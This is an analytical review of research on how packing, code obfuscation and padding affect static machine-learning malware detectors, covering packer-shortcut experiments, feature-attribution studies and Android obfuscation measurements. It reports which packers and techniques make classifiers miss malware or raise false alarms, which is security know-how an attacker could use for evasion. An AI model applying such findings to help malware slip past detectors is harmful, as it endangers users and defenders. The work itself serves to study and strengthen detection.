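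The forest correctly classified 76.6% of the packed benign files, so it had not simply learned that packed files are malicious. The packed and unpacked benign files are different programs, perhaps of different types and from different publishers, so factors other than packing could explain some of the 21-point gap in false alarms.

Testing a classifier on the same files before and after packing avoids this problem. In *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) trained two models on about two million files, split almost evenly between benign and malicious. One was a byte n-gram model with a million features, and the other was MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. They tested both models on about 80,000 other files, then packed those files with UPX and tested the models again.

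| Model | Benign files flagged, before and after packing | Malware missed, before and after packing |
|---|---|---|
| Byte n-grams | 7.9% → 25.2% | 1.3% → 5.0% |
| MalConv | 9.3% → 31.9% | 2.8% → 7.8% |

UPX doesn't alter a program's behaviour, so packing itself caused the rise in errors. The false positive rate rose by 17 and 23 percentage points, while the share of missed malware rose by only 4 or 5. If packing had just removed information, it could have raised either error rate. Fleshman and colleagues think the likely cause is that packed files were much more common among the malware in the training data than among the benign files.

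Their test covers only one packer, and both models had high false positive rates from the start. But the bias remained even though their training set was about 250 times the size of the one in Experiment I. Geirhos and colleagues likewise argue that, in machine learning generally, systematic biases remain in very large datasets because collecting more data in the same way reproduces them.

### Packers are easy to recognise

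A classifier can use packing as a shortcut only if it can detect packing. In Experiment II, Aghakhani and colleagues ignored the benign and malicious labels and trained a forest to identify the packer that had produced each file. They used 107,471 files for training and 46,059 for testing, spread evenly over the nine packers. Precision (the share of files assigned to a packer that really came from it) and recall (the share of a packer's files that the forest identified) were both 99.99% for every packer. The static features are therefore enough to identify the packer almost perfectly, whatever other information packing removes from them.

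Experiment III reversed the pairing of packers and labels between training and testing. The researchers trained a forest on benign files from four of the nine packers and malicious files from the other five, then tested it on benign files from the five and malicious files from the four. They repeated this for all 126 ways of dividing the packers into groups of four and five. Accuracy ranged from 0.01% to 12.57%.

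Guessing would have scored about 50%. A score near zero means that the forest gave almost every file the wrong label, which requires a cue that reliably predicts the wrong label. The forest labelled files by packer, and the programs inside them made very little difference. It would presumably have looked almost perfect if the researchers had tested it on new files with the original pairing.

The researchers built this dataset so that the packer predicted the label perfectly, which meant a learning algorithm needed no other cue. The experiment therefore shows what a forest does with such a cue, but not how strong the cue is in ordinary collections. The wild dataset gives some idea of that. Signature tools could name the packer of 9,448 files, about a fifth of the packed ones, and found traces of 48 packers.

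| Packer | Benign files | Malicious files |
|---|---|---|
| UPX | 1,025 | 2,187 |
| Armadillo | 678 | 676 |
| PECompact | 49 | 307 |
| MPRESS | 3 | 955 |
| Simple Packer (dxpack) | 0 | 2,293 |

UPX is a weak cue in this collection because it accounts for 8.1% of the packed benign files and 6.5% of the malicious ones. MPRESS and dxpack are strong cues. The researchers counted 13 packers whose signatures appeared only in malicious files. They caution that this may not hold for the whole dataset, because they could not identify most of the packers in it.

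### Adding packed benign files to the training set

One possible remedy is to train on packed benign files as well. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this on the wild dataset in Experiment IV. They kept the training set at 3,077 benign and 3,077 malicious files and raised the packed share of the benign files from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. Half of the benign files in the test set were packed, the highest share the antivirus vendor had seen among its customers' benign files.

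As the share of packed files in the benign training set rose, the forest's false positive rate on packed files fell, and it missed slightly more malware. Its false positive rate on unpacked benign files climbed from 3.18% to 16.24%, partly because the training set had a fixed size. Each packed benign file replaced an unpacked one, so by the end the forest was trained on no unpacked files. The starting rate of 3.18% was also misleadingly low. All the malware was packed, so a forest could classify unpacked files correctly just by detecting that they were unpacked. A detector that used this rule outside the laboratory would miss unpacked malware.

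The result of Experiment IV is hard to interpret because the packed benign and malicious files in the wild dataset came from different mixes of packers. A forest could have lowered its error by learning which packers legitimate companies use. Experiment V removed this possibility by taking the packed files from the laboratory dataset, with equal numbers from each packer. The unpacked benign files still came from the wild dataset.

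With no packed benign files in training, the forest flagged 99.76% of the packed benign test files, compared with 23.40% in Experiment I. The rate was probably much higher because the same nine packers produced both the malware in the training set and the benign files in the test set. When all the benign training files were packed, the rate fell to 16.03%. In that case, the forest flagged 12.24% of all benign test files and missed 11.16% of the malware. If half of the benign test files were again unpacked, the forest flagged about 8% of the unpacked ones.

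Aghakhani and colleagues were surprised that the forest did this well, since many experts had assumed that packing leaves a static classifier no useful information. However, its false positive rate of 12% is more than a hundred times the 0.1% that the antivirus industry aims for. The result may also be slightly inflated, because the researchers describe splitting the files at random, and the laboratory dataset contains many programs in several packed versions. One version of a program could therefore be in the training set and another in the test set.

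In Experiment V, the researchers also trained a support vector machine on the same mixes as the forest. The reported number of features each classifier used shows how the task changed.

| Packed share of benign training files | Features used by the forest | Features used by the support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,019 | 42 |
| 20% | 8,015 | 378 |
| 40% | 8,799 | 546 |
| 60% | 9,235 | 728 |
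| 80% | 9,626 | 766 |
| 100% | 9,410 | 803 |

When no benign files were packed, the support vector machine used only 42 of the 56,543 features. Of these, 24 described the file's sections, 14 came from the Rich Header, three came from the other headers, and one was the file's size or entropy. None came from imports, strings, byte n-grams or instructions. These features are enough to tell packed files from unpacked ones, which was all the task required. When a fifth of the benign files were packed, it used nine times as many features.

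In the wild dataset, the forest used 8,725 features with no packed benign files and 9,581 when a fifth of the benign files were packed, so there was no comparable jump. The shortcut was probably less reliable there because the packers varied more. A less reliable shortcut also fits the much lower false positive rate in Experiment I.

Aghakhani and colleagues saw the same trends with MalConv, though it had less data than it needs to perform well. In *Packing Induced Bias in Deep Learning Malware Classifiers*, Kalapala and Zhang (2026) trained a neural network on images made from program files. Adding packed benign files at first helped the network recognise benign files, but its results became unstable as they added more. They attribute this instability to packing artifacts dominating what the network had learned.

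### What is left when the packer gives nothing away

The forest in Experiment V must have used something other than the packer's identity. To find out what, Aghakhani and colleagues trained and tested a separate forest for each packer, using only files packed with that tool. False positive rates ranged from 3.54% for Petite to 9.93% for PECompact, and false negative rates from 2.70% for PELock to 8.85% for tElock. Benign and malicious files therefore still differ after the same tool has packed them.

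They then repeated the training with one family of features at a time. Rich Header features alone gave 89.03% accuracy on files packed with Themida, which preserves that header. Imported functions alone gave 89.11% on files packed with UPX. Instruction n-grams, the features closest to the program's actual operations, gave only about 50% on files packed with Obsidium, tElock or Themida, no better than guessing. The forest trained on all the features still worked for these three packers.

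The declared size of the program's initialised data was the most important header feature for every packer except UPX. Malicious files had larger values than benign ones after packing with kkrunchy, Obsidium, PECompact, tElock or Themida, and smaller values after packing with MPRESS, PELock or Petite. With UPX, the two classes had similar values. A program's behaviour does not change with the tool that packs it, so a feature whose meaning reverses from one packer to another cannot be measuring behaviour. The researchers conclude that packers preserve information that helps predict the label but does not necessarily reflect what the program does. It is unclear whether this information helps with an unfamiliar packer, which they tested separately.

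### Which features matter most?

Mohammed and Zhang went back to the wild dataset to identify the features behind the classifiers' verdicts. They report that 85 to 90% of the most important features had nothing to do with malicious behaviour. They found this in each of six mixes of files, in which 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the benign files were packed. Each mix had 8,792 files, half of them packed malware, as in the original experiments.

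Their main classifier was TabNet, a neural network for tabular data. TabNet is hard to inspect directly, so they used TRUSTEE, a tool that Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) introduced in *AI/ML for Network Security*. TRUSTEE explains a model by imitating it with a single decision tree. It takes a sample of the training data, records the classifier's prediction for each item, and trains a tree to reproduce those predictions. It then finds the items on which the tree and the classifier disagree, adds them to the sample with the classifier's predictions, and trains another tree.

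After a set number of rounds, TRUSTEE keeps the tree with the highest fidelity, meaning the closest agreement with the classifier, and prunes it to the few branches that handle the most data. It repeats this process several times and returns the tree that agrees most with the others. Mohammed and Zhang used 20 rounds and 10 repetitions, and ran the procedure on five selections of files for each mix. They then looked up each leading feature in the program files and decided, with help from security experts, whether it reflected behaviour.

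When none of the benign files were packed, the top feature in four of the five runs was a trace of Microsoft's compiler. It occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 unpacked benign files and in fewer than 400 of the packed malicious ones. Packing compresses or encrypts the code that contains this trace, so its presence mainly shows that a file is unpacked. The highest section entropy, a direct sign of packing, was among the top three features in two runs.

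Once some benign files were packed, fragments of digital certificates became the leading features. Software companies sign their finished files, and the signature sits outside the packed sections, so it remains readable. In one run with 40% of the benign files packed, the top fragment occurred in 63% of the benign files and 4% of the malicious ones. Other leading features were pieces of text from function names, installers and version information. Certificate fragments were still the leading features when every file was packed. They may also explain why byte n-grams made up 44 to 49 of the forest's 50 most important features in Experiment IV, which used the same collection.

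### How far to trust the attributions

The surrogate tree is a simplified copy of the classifier, and pruning makes it easier to read but somewhat less faithful to the classifier. Mohammed and Zhang report their classifiers' accuracy but give no figures for how closely the trees matched them. Each round began with a sample of about 880 files, a tenth of the total, described by more than 56,000 features. With so few files and so many features, a tree can easily pick up chance patterns.

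A single tree can also make a classifier look more dependent on one feature than it is. The n-grams from one certificate tend to occur together, so once a tree has split on one, it gains little from splitting on the others. It may assign half of the total importance to one n-gram even if the classifier spreads that reliance over dozens. This would explain why different runs identified different n-grams from the same kind of certificate. The kind of feature is therefore a more reliable finding than any individual feature or score.

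Mohammed and Zhang labelled features by hand as behaviour or artifacts, and the line they drew between the two is debatable. They treated instruction sequences as signs of behaviour because they come from executable code. But they labelled the compiler trace that topped their list an artifact, although it is also a sequence of ordinary instructions that happens to be readable as text. In the fourth run on that mix, the top feature was an instruction sequence found in 78% of the unpacked benign files and 14% of the packed malware. By their rule it counts as behaviour, though it looks like another sign that a file is unpacked. The 85 to 90% figure could therefore be an underestimate.

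A column named "similarity" was among the top three features in three of the five runs on the same mix. Its name matches none of the nine feature families that Aghakhani and colleagues describe, and Mohammed and Zhang do not explain it. They had removed columns that recorded VirusTotal's verdicts. If "similarity" was also left over from building the dataset, it would have distorted the results for this mix.

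They repeated the analysis with XGBoost, an implementation of gradient-boosted trees, and concluded that the reliance on artifacts came from the data and not from the choice of model. The results for the mix without packed benign files are doubtful and give this conclusion almost no support. The leading feature and its importance score are the same for XGBoost and TabNet in all five runs, to three decimal places. Two such different models are unlikely to produce identical scores, so a copying error is the most likely explanation. The conclusion has reasonable support in other mixes, such as those with 40% and 80% of the benign files packed, where the scores differ between the models and certificate fragments lead for both.

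The five runs on the first mix were not independent either. Mohammed and Zhang wanted selections that overlapped as little as possible, but this mix needs all 4,396 unpacked benign files in the wild dataset. Every run therefore used the same benign half, so the agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it seems.

Their results on EMBER are weaker still. In two of three runs, the surrogate tree gave all the importance to one feature, a measure of byte entropy in one run and a single imported function in the other. They conclude that the classifier relied on one feature at a time. But the classifier had 500 trees and was more than 95% accurate, and one imported function could hardly provide that accuracy. More likely, the surrogate trees had shrunk to a single split and no longer described the classifier well.

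Jacobs and colleagues warn that TRUSTEE's output is not enough to diagnose a shortcut, because a tree with very few features can also mean that the task is easy. They recommend removing the top features, retraining the classifier and measuring the change in accuracy. Mohammed and Zhang did not do this, so their study identifies features associated with the classifier's verdicts but does not test how much the classifier depends on them. Experiment III is stronger evidence of dependence because it changed the cue and measured the result.

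Bettaieb, D'hooge and colleagues (2025), in *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?*, found that very simple models did about as well as deep learning on several malware datasets. One of these models, One-Rule, classifies files by a single feature. Either the datasets contain shortcuts or their malware is simply easy to tell from their benign files, and accuracy on them does not show which.

Whether a feature reflects behaviour is also separate from whether it is a shortcut, which Geirhos and colleagues define by its failure when conditions change. Certificate fragments do not show what a program does, but legitimate companies sign their software more often than malware authors do, and this could remain true for years. However, the n-gram records only that certificate data is present, not that the signature is valid. Even a valid signature does not guarantee that a program is benign, since Aghakhani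 and colleagues point out that malware such as Stuxnet carried valid signatures.

### Empty space left by the compiler

Neural networks that read raw bytes have no feature list, so researchers have to test which parts of a file affect the score. Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) did this for MalConv and a deeper network, BBDNN, both trained on EMBER, in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*. They focused on the DOS header, the overlay and the slack, none of which should matter. Slack is the unused space that compilers leave between sections because each section has to start at a multiple of a fixed size.

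They used integrated gradients, a method that moves step by step from an empty file to the real one and adds up how strongly the network's output responds to each byte along the way. For a file $x$ with attributions $g(x)$, the share of a region $R$ is

$$\frac{\lVert g_R(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert g(x)\rVert^2}$$

where $g_R(x)$ contains only the attributions for bytes in that region. A share of 1 would mean that the region accounted for the whole score. They averaged the shares over 210 benign files from a new Windows 11 installation and 210 malicious files, 30 from each of seven types of malware.

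| Network | Files | Code | Slack | DOS header |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Benign | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| MalConv | Malicious | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| BBDNN | Benign | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| BBDNN | Malicious | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Code received the largest share of attribution in every case, which is more encouraging than the results of Mohammed and Zhang. But for benign files, slack space accounted for a quarter of MalConv's attribution and two fifths of BBDNN's, though it does nothing when the program runs. Perasso and colleagues suggest that the networks may rely too much on this unused space.

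The overlay's share was zero in every case, probably because the overlay comes at the end of a file and most of the files were longer than a megabyte. MalConv reads only the first megabyte and BBDNN only the first 100 kilobytes, so neither network could have used the certificate data in those longer files, though they might have learned from it in shorter ones.

Perasso and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and note that larger regions contribute more to the total, so some of the difference between benign and malicious files may come from how much slack they contain. All the benign files came from one Windows folder, so Microsoft's build tools could also explain part of the pattern. Even where code makes up a large share of the total, this does not show that the networks recognise behaviour. The code section also contains compiler traces like the one that topped Mohammed and Zhang's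 list. In a packed file, the first executable section, which Perasso and colleagues counted as code, may contain little more than the packer's routine for restoring the original program.

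## How well do classifiers handle packers they were not trained on?

Static classifiers are unreliable on packers they were not trained on. Every real-world packer that researchers have tested leaves some useful traces of the original program, and a classifier can learn to use them if its training data includes that packer's output. But the traces differ between packers, so a classifier that works well on eight packers may flag most benign files packed with a ninth as malicious.

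### What survives packing

In Experiment VI, Aghakhani and colleagues trained each forest on the output of a single packer, and all the false positive and false negative rates stayed below 10%.

Part of the explanation is that Windows reads a program's headers before any of its code runs, so, as Fleshman and colleagues point out, a packer cannot hide them. Forests that used only header features were more than 90% accurate for each of the nine packers, and forests that used only section features scored between 91.23% and 96.72%. Most packers also leave resource headers readable, even when they encrypt the resources.

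Other traces survive packing with only some tools. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a random forest that used only instruction n-grams, where guessing would score 50%.

| Packer | Share of files that keep the Rich Header | Do imported functions still help? | Accuracy from instruction n-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petite | All | Yes | 89.01% |
| UPX | All | Yes | 77.04% |
| PECompact | All | Yes | 65.75% |
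| Themida | All | No | About 50% |
| tElock | All | No | About 50% |
| Obsidium | 29.82% | Yes | About 50% |
| PELock | 20.60% | Yes | 88.72% |
| MPRESS | 19.84% | Yes | 88.27% |
| kkrunchy | 19.68% | No | 77.25% |

Surprisingly, instruction n-grams work for some packers that compress or encrypt the code. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) suggests one reason is that some packers encrypt weakly with a fixed key, so a distinctive sequence in the original program becomes an equally distinctive sequence in the packed one. The paper also found almost no correlation between how often a malware family is packed and how accurately static features detect it.

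These traces can predict the label without reflecting behaviour. Among files packed with Obsidium, 53% of malicious files and 16% of benign ones import a function that closes Windows registry entries. With PELock, the shares are 3.8% and 3.3%, so the import is informative for Obsidium but nearly useless for PELock. Almost all files packed with Petite import a function for showing message boxes (99.9% of benign files and 98.5% of malicious ones), presumably because Petite's own routine uses it. The entropy of the section where execution starts is an important feature for MPRESS, averaging 6.16 for benign files and 5.77 for malicious ones, but it doesn't help for Obsidium, where it is always close to 8.

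Some of the signal may also come from an earlier round of packing. All the malware in the wild dataset was already packed when the researchers ran it through their nine tools, but 4,396 of the 17,043 benign files were not. The tools therefore recompressed data in every malicious file, but compressed ordinary code in those benign files. This probably affected the sizes and entropies of the output files, so a forest could have learned partly from traces of the first packer.

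A detector that relies on a single kind of feature is more vulnerable when packing hides that feature. *Delphi Scanner* (2026) describes a detector based on imported functions, whose recall (the share of malware it catches) differed by 5.08 percentage points between packed and unpacked variants. The paper attributes the gap to packed files exposing only the imports of the routine that unpacks them.

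### Leaving one packer out

In Experiment VIII, Aghakhani and colleagues tested whether a forest trained on some packers could classify files from another. They trained it on 83,760 files, with 5,235 benign and 5,235 malicious files from each of eight packers, and tested it on the same number from the ninth. They repeated this with each packer held out, and also ran the whole experiment without byte n-grams.

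| Packer left out of training | Benign files flagged | Malware missed | Benign files flagged, without byte n-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petite | 5.16% | 4.47% | 12.45% |
| MPRESS | 5.43% | 4.53% | 28.65% |
| Themida | 6.21% | 3.29% | 21.28% |
| PELock | 7.30% | 3.74% | 26.06% |
| UPX | 11.21% | 4.34% | 17.52% |
| Obsidium | 17.42% | 3.32% | 70.09% |
| tElock | 43.65% | 2.02% | 73.98% |
| PECompact | 47.49% | 2.14% | 42.75% |
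| kkrunchy | 83.06% | 2.50% | 55.97% |

The forest transferred fairly well to six packers and badly to the other three. Nearly all the extra errors were false alarms, and the share of missed malware stayed below 5% throughout. Files from the three difficult packers still contained useful information. A forest trained on kkrunchy's own output in Experiment VI flagged only 9.38% of the benign files, so the forest in Experiment VIII had learned to rely on the wrong traces.

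In every round, the most important features were byte n-grams from the headers of .CAB archives stored among a program's resources. In the wild dataset, 6,717 benign files (39%) and 1,269 malicious files (4%) had these features. An archive header has no bearing on whether a program is harmful, but in this collection it was a good sign that a file was benign. Most packers preserve these headers, and the researchers had packed each program with several tools, so the laboratory dataset contained 28,765 benign and 2,428 malicious files with them.

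A forest that relies on archive headers as a sign of benign software will tend to flag benign files that lack them. Only 181 of the 5,235 benign files that tElock managed to pack (3.5%) contained these headers. This seems to be because tElock could pack few programs that had them, since the researchers describe a shortage of suitable files and don't say that the tool removes the headers. The false positive rate of 43.65% therefore reflects a different mix of benign programs as well as an unfamiliar packer.

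The same explanation fits PECompact less well. About 20% of the benign files packed with it (1,095 of 5,610) still had the cue, and removing all byte n-grams barely changed the false positive rate, so other features must also have contributed to the forest's false positives.

With kkrunchy, the problem was another resource, the version information that software companies attach to their programs. Most packers keep it, and the forest learned to use it, but kkrunchy strips it out. Removing byte n-grams from the features lowered the false positive rate for kkrunchy from 83% to 56%, but raised it for seven of the other packers, in Obsidium's case from 17% to 70%.

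Even the good results may overstate how well the classifier handles unseen packers. The laboratory dataset contains the same programs packed by different tools, and the paper describes no step that kept all versions of a program on the same side of the split. If the researchers drew the files for each packer independently, a benign program had about a 31% chance of being in the sample for any one packer, and about a 95% chance of being in at least one of the eight training samples. The forest could therefore have been trained on most of the benign test programs, packed with a different tool, and could have classified them using whatever remnants both packers preserved. The three failures are more striking given this possible advantage.

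Which packers cause trouble also depends on the model. With PELock left out of training, a support vector machine flagged 61.32% of the benign files, compared with the forest's 7.30%, but it did slightly better than the forest on UPX. MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, was only 52% to 61% accurate on every withheld packer. It had far less training data than its designers used, which may explain part of that failure. Kalapala and Zhang, working with images of program files, also found that a neural network performed well only on packers it had seen in training.

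### Between the laboratory and the wild

Withholding one of nine known packers is an easy test, because malware authors often write their own packers. In Experiments VII and IX, Aghakhani and colleagues trained classifiers on one of their two datasets and tested them on the other, swapping the datasets between experiments.

In Experiment VII, the researchers trained the random forest on the wild dataset, with half of the benign files packed, and tested it on the laboratory files. It missed at most 1.72% of the malware, but only because it flagged so many files as malicious. The false positive rate ranged from 43.41% for Themida to 100% for kkrunchy, and the highest accuracy for any packer was 78.19%.

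The researchers then repeated the test using only features from the Rich Header. For the five packers that always keep this header, the false positive rate dropped sharply, for example from 74.85% to 8.44% for Petite and from 50.46% to 18.32% for UPX. For the four that usually strip it, the random forest flagged nearly every file as malicious.

Giving the forest 66 features instead of 56,543 improved its results on more than half of the packers. Aghakhani and colleagues argue that the full model relied on the features that best separated the files in the wild dataset, and that these no longer helped once the packers had changed the files. Training cannot identify which features will survive a packer that is absent from the training data. The Rich Header does not describe behaviour either, but five of the nine packers leave it intact.

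In Experiment IX, the researchers did the reverse, training the forest on laboratory files drawn evenly from the packers and testing it on packed files from the wild dataset. It flagged only 7.27% of the benign files as malicious but missed 41.84% of the malware.

The errors had reversed direction, and the paper does not explain why. One possibility is the double packing in the laboratory dataset, which meant the forest was trained on malware with two layers of packing and then tested on malware with one. Another is custom packers, since signature tools could identify the packer for only about a fifth of the packed files in the wild dataset. Whatever the cause, an unfamiliar packer does not always make a classifier flag too many benign files. A vendor that trained only on files it had packed itself could miss a large share of real malware and still see a fairly normal false positive rate.

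### Transfer depends on the layout of the file

Some detectors turn a file into a greyscale picture, with one pixel for each byte, and feed it to a neural network built for images. Several studies reported accuracies of 95 to 99% for such networks on packed malware. Some researchers concluded that image-based detection is robust to packing, but more recent studies dispute this.

*Assessing the Impact of Packing on Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection and Classification* (Gibert, Totosis and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) found that image-based detectors handled packing worse than other static detectors, according to Rietveldt's *Classifying Packed Malware with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026). Rietveldt also cites the 2024 study's warning that near-perfect accuracies in earlier work often come from overfitting to simple, biased datasets. Aghakhani and colleagues similarly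 found that a classifier can score well on packed files by learning which packers go with which label.

Rietveldt's own study, a bachelor's thesis, examined which kinds of packing stop a classifier from transferring to other packers. It used 19,735 artificial samples, modelled on malware but with the harmful code removed, in 12 malware families and two benign classes. The eleven packing configurations ranged from UPX and MPRESS to simple routines that compressed or encrypted only the code section. Rietveldt trained a separate image network for each configuration and tested it on all the others. Rietveldt split the training and test files by unpacked original, so no program appeared in both sets under different packing. This removes the weakness in Experiment VIII.

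The thesis reports macro F1, which combines precision and recall, averages them over the classes and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Every network scored above 0.99 on the packer it was trained on, except the three UPX configurations, which scored 0.95, 0.86 and 0.80.

| Training files | Test files | Macro F1 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpacked | Code section encrypted | 0.69 |
| Unpacked | Code section compressed | 0.68 |
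| Code section compressed | Code section encrypted | 0.83 |
| Code section encrypted | Code section compressed | 0.69 |
| Unpacked, or only the code section changed | UPX, MPRESS or Mangle | 0.15 or less |

Networks trained on compressed files also worked on encrypted files, and vice versa, although compression and encryption change the bytes in quite different ways. Transfer depended on whether the packer kept the file's layout. UPX, MPRESS and an obfuscator called Mangle rearrange the whole file, and networks trained on unpacked or lightly packed files failed on all three. Transfer could also fail between configurations of the same packer. Networks trained on either of two UPX configurations scored about 0.85 on the other, but only about 0.35 on a third, which used a different compression method.

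Rietveldt then replaced parts of the test files with random noise to see which parts the networks needed. When a packer had compressed or encrypted the code, the networks relied more on the data section, which the packer had not changed. The networks had also learned from encrypted code, but only when every file shared the same key. Masking the code lowered the score to 0.95 and 0.88 for the two configurations with a fixed key, while the score stayed at 0.98 for the two with random keys. A fixed key turns identical code into identical encrypted bytes, which a network can recognise, as *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* had suggested.

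These results are more useful for explaining a mechanism than for predicting error rates. The network for unpacked files scored a perfect 1.000, which suggests that the artificial families were unusually easy to tell apart, and Rietveldt warns that they may be too uniform. The difficulties with UPX occurred only in four families of Linux botnet software. Many of those files were large, so shrinking their images to a fixed size may have destroyed detail that the network needed.

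### When the packer hides everything

Random keys matter even more when a packer encrypts the whole program. In Experiment X, Aghakhani and colleagues used their own packer, which stores the encrypted program in the overlay of a file that is otherwise always the same. They trained a forest on 11,929 benign and 11,929 malicious files from this packer and tested it on 5,113 of each. Because the encryption hides all of the original program, they expected the forest to do no better than guessing, but it was 72.67% accurate.

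File size and entropy accounted for most of this. Benign programs in the wild dataset tend to be larger than malicious ones, even after encryption. A larger program also produces a larger overlay, so random-looking bytes make up more of the file and raise its overall entropy. Both features therefore reveal only the original program's size, and they would not help with a collection in which malware was as large as benign software.

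Without those two features, accuracy fell to 56.85%. That is still well above chance, since random guessing on 10,226 test files would nearly always score within one percentage point of 50%. Yet the forest should have had nothing left to learn from, because the only features that still varied between files were strings and byte n-grams, which were random noise from encrypted bytes.

Aghakhani and colleagues attribute the earlier gain in accuracy to the surplus of malware in the collection from which they had selected the strings and n-grams. When they repeated the selection on a balanced set that contained only these encrypted programs, accuracy fell to exactly 50%. The encryption was the same in both runs, so the earlier gain must have depended on which accidental matches the feature list included, not on signs of malice that the packer had failed to hide.

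The repeat changed both the balance of the classes and the kind of files, so it does not show which change was responsible. The n-grams are an unlikely source of accidental matches, because a given six-byte sequence almost never appears by chance in encrypted data. Short strings are more plausible. A particular four-character string has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing as a separate string in a megabyte of random bytes, and the list held 16,900 strings. If many of them were that short, larger files would have contained more of them by chance, giving the forest an indirect measure of file size after the researchers had removed the direct one. In either case, the forest was scoring accidental matches in random bytes.

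When a packer encrypts a program's content, no static feature of that content can separate malicious files from legitimate ones. A classifier can either label every file from that packer malicious or let them all through, although Aghakhani and colleagues conclude that it must label them all malicious. Which mistake does less harm depends on how many legitimate programs use the packer.

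## What happens when code is rewritten or padded instead of packed?

Rewriting and padding leave a program's code visible, so a static classifier usually has more features to use than it does after packing. Each technique alters only some features, and accuracy drops mainly when the classifier depends on those. Most of the evidence comes from Android, where apps are easy to take apart and rebuild and legitimate developers routinely obfuscate their code.

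### Obfuscation in ordinary apps

An Android app comes as an APK, a compressed archive of compiled code, resources such as images, and a manifest. The manifest lists the permissions the app requests, such as access to text messages, and its components, such as screens and background services. Android's standard development software includes a free tool that replaces the names in an app's code with meaningless ones, so basic obfuscation costs a developer very little.

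Niroshan, Seneviratne and Seneviratne (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Code Obfuscation Practices in the Google Play Store*, trained classifiers to recognise obfuscated code and applied them to 548,967 apps. The classifiers classified 56.25% as obfuscated. The share was about 66% for apps last updated in 2023 and about 93% for the 1,000 most popular. Of the obfuscated apps, 99.62% used renaming, 81.04% had altered control flow (the order in which instructions run), and 62.76% had encrypted strings.

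The exact numbers are uncertain. Ferrari, Alecci and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps*, ran the same detector on ten apps they knew to be unobfuscated, and it flagged nine as obfuscated. The detector's developers had earlier found no false alarms on 17 Google Play apps that they had labelled unobfuscated by hand. Both samples are too small to establish its error rate.

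Ferrari and colleagues estimated how common obfuscation is by having a large language model read part of the code of 1,000 Google Play apps from 2026. The model classed 72% of the apps as obfuscated when the cut-off was more than a tenth of the sampled classes (units of code), and 28% when it was nine tenths. Two researchers then inspected 88 of the apps by hand and found that 82% of those flagged at the lower cut-off were obfuscated, which would bring the 72% down to about 60%. On that estimate, a detector that treated obfuscation as a sign of malware would flag more than half of ordinary apps.

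### Which features change

In *Light up that Droid!* (2025), Molina-Coronado, Ruggia and colleagues compared seven families of static features before and after obfuscation. They took apps from a research archive, counting an app as benign if no antivirus engine on VirusTotal flagged it and as malicious if at least seven did. They discarded apps that already looked obfuscated and ran the rest through three open-source tools, applying five kinds of obfuscation one at a time. Unlike many earlier studies, they obfuscated both benign and malicious apps.

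Five of the families are permissions (683 features), components (85,476), API functions, which are the library functions an app calls (66,118), pairs of consecutive opcodes (25,354) and strings (39,793). Another covers the types and sizes of the files in the APK (65,986). The last is a mixed group of 35,387 specialised features from earlier detectors, including traces of how data moves from sensitive sources to places where it could leak. Their designers had claimed that some of these specialised features would resist obfuscation.

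The researchers measured how many feature values stayed exactly the same. Each range in the table runs from the tool that preserved the fewest values to the tool that preserved the most.

| Technique | Features that change most (share unchanged) | Features that change little (share unchanged) |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming: classes, functions and fields get meaningless names | Components (22–100%), API functions (48–72%) | Permissions, strings, opcode pairs (97% or more) |
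| Encryption: strings and bundled files are readable only at run time | Strings (1–3%) | Permissions, components, API functions (99% or more), opcode pairs (96–98%) |
| Call indirection: extra functions sit between a caller and the function it calls | Specialised features (41–67%), API functions (49–72%) | Permissions, components, strings (100%) |
| Reflection: the app looks up a function by name while running | API functions (41–99%) | Components (100%), strings (90–100%) |
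| Junk code and reordering: useless instructions and rearranged blocks | Opcode pairs (11–27%), specialised features (35–66%) | Permissions, components, API functions, strings (100%) |

An app that steals text messages, for example, must request permission to read them, and that request stays in the manifest under nearly all of these techniques. The app's instruction patterns are much easier to change.

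The ranges are wide because the tools differ. One tool renamed classes from Android and its shared libraries as well as the developer's own, which changed most of the component features, while another left those features almost unchanged. Reflection hid far more API functions when the tool converted calls with few checks. A result for renaming or reflection from a single tool may therefore depend more on the tool than on the technique.

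Except when inserting junk code, the tools also used no randomness, so the same input always gave the same output. Two apps that share a class name still share one after the same tool renames it. This predictability leaves tool artifacts, much as a packer's fixed encryption key does.

### When a change in features changes the verdict

Molina-Coronado and colleagues then trained a separate random forest on each family, using 1,345 benign and 1,211 malicious apps, none of them obfuscated. They checked whether other apps got the same verdict before and after obfuscation. In the table, a score of 1 means every app kept its verdict. The scores are averages over the tools that worked for each technique.

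| Feature family | Malware caught / benign flagged, unobfuscated apps | Renaming | Encryption | Call indirection | Reflection | Junk code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 87% / 16% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Components | 81% / 16% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| API functions | 93% / 8% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Strings | 91% / 8% | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
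| Opcode pairs | 88% / 25% | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Specialised features | 77% / 14% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| File types and sizes | 27% / 20% | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Call indirection altered between 28% and 51% of the API features without changing any verdicts. The tools had inserted new functions with random names, and a forest can't usefully split on a name that occurs in hardly any training app. About 90% of the file type and size features stayed the same, yet most verdicts changed. The forest trained on these features was close to guessing even on unobfuscated apps, and obfuscation changes some of the features it could use, such as the size of the APK.

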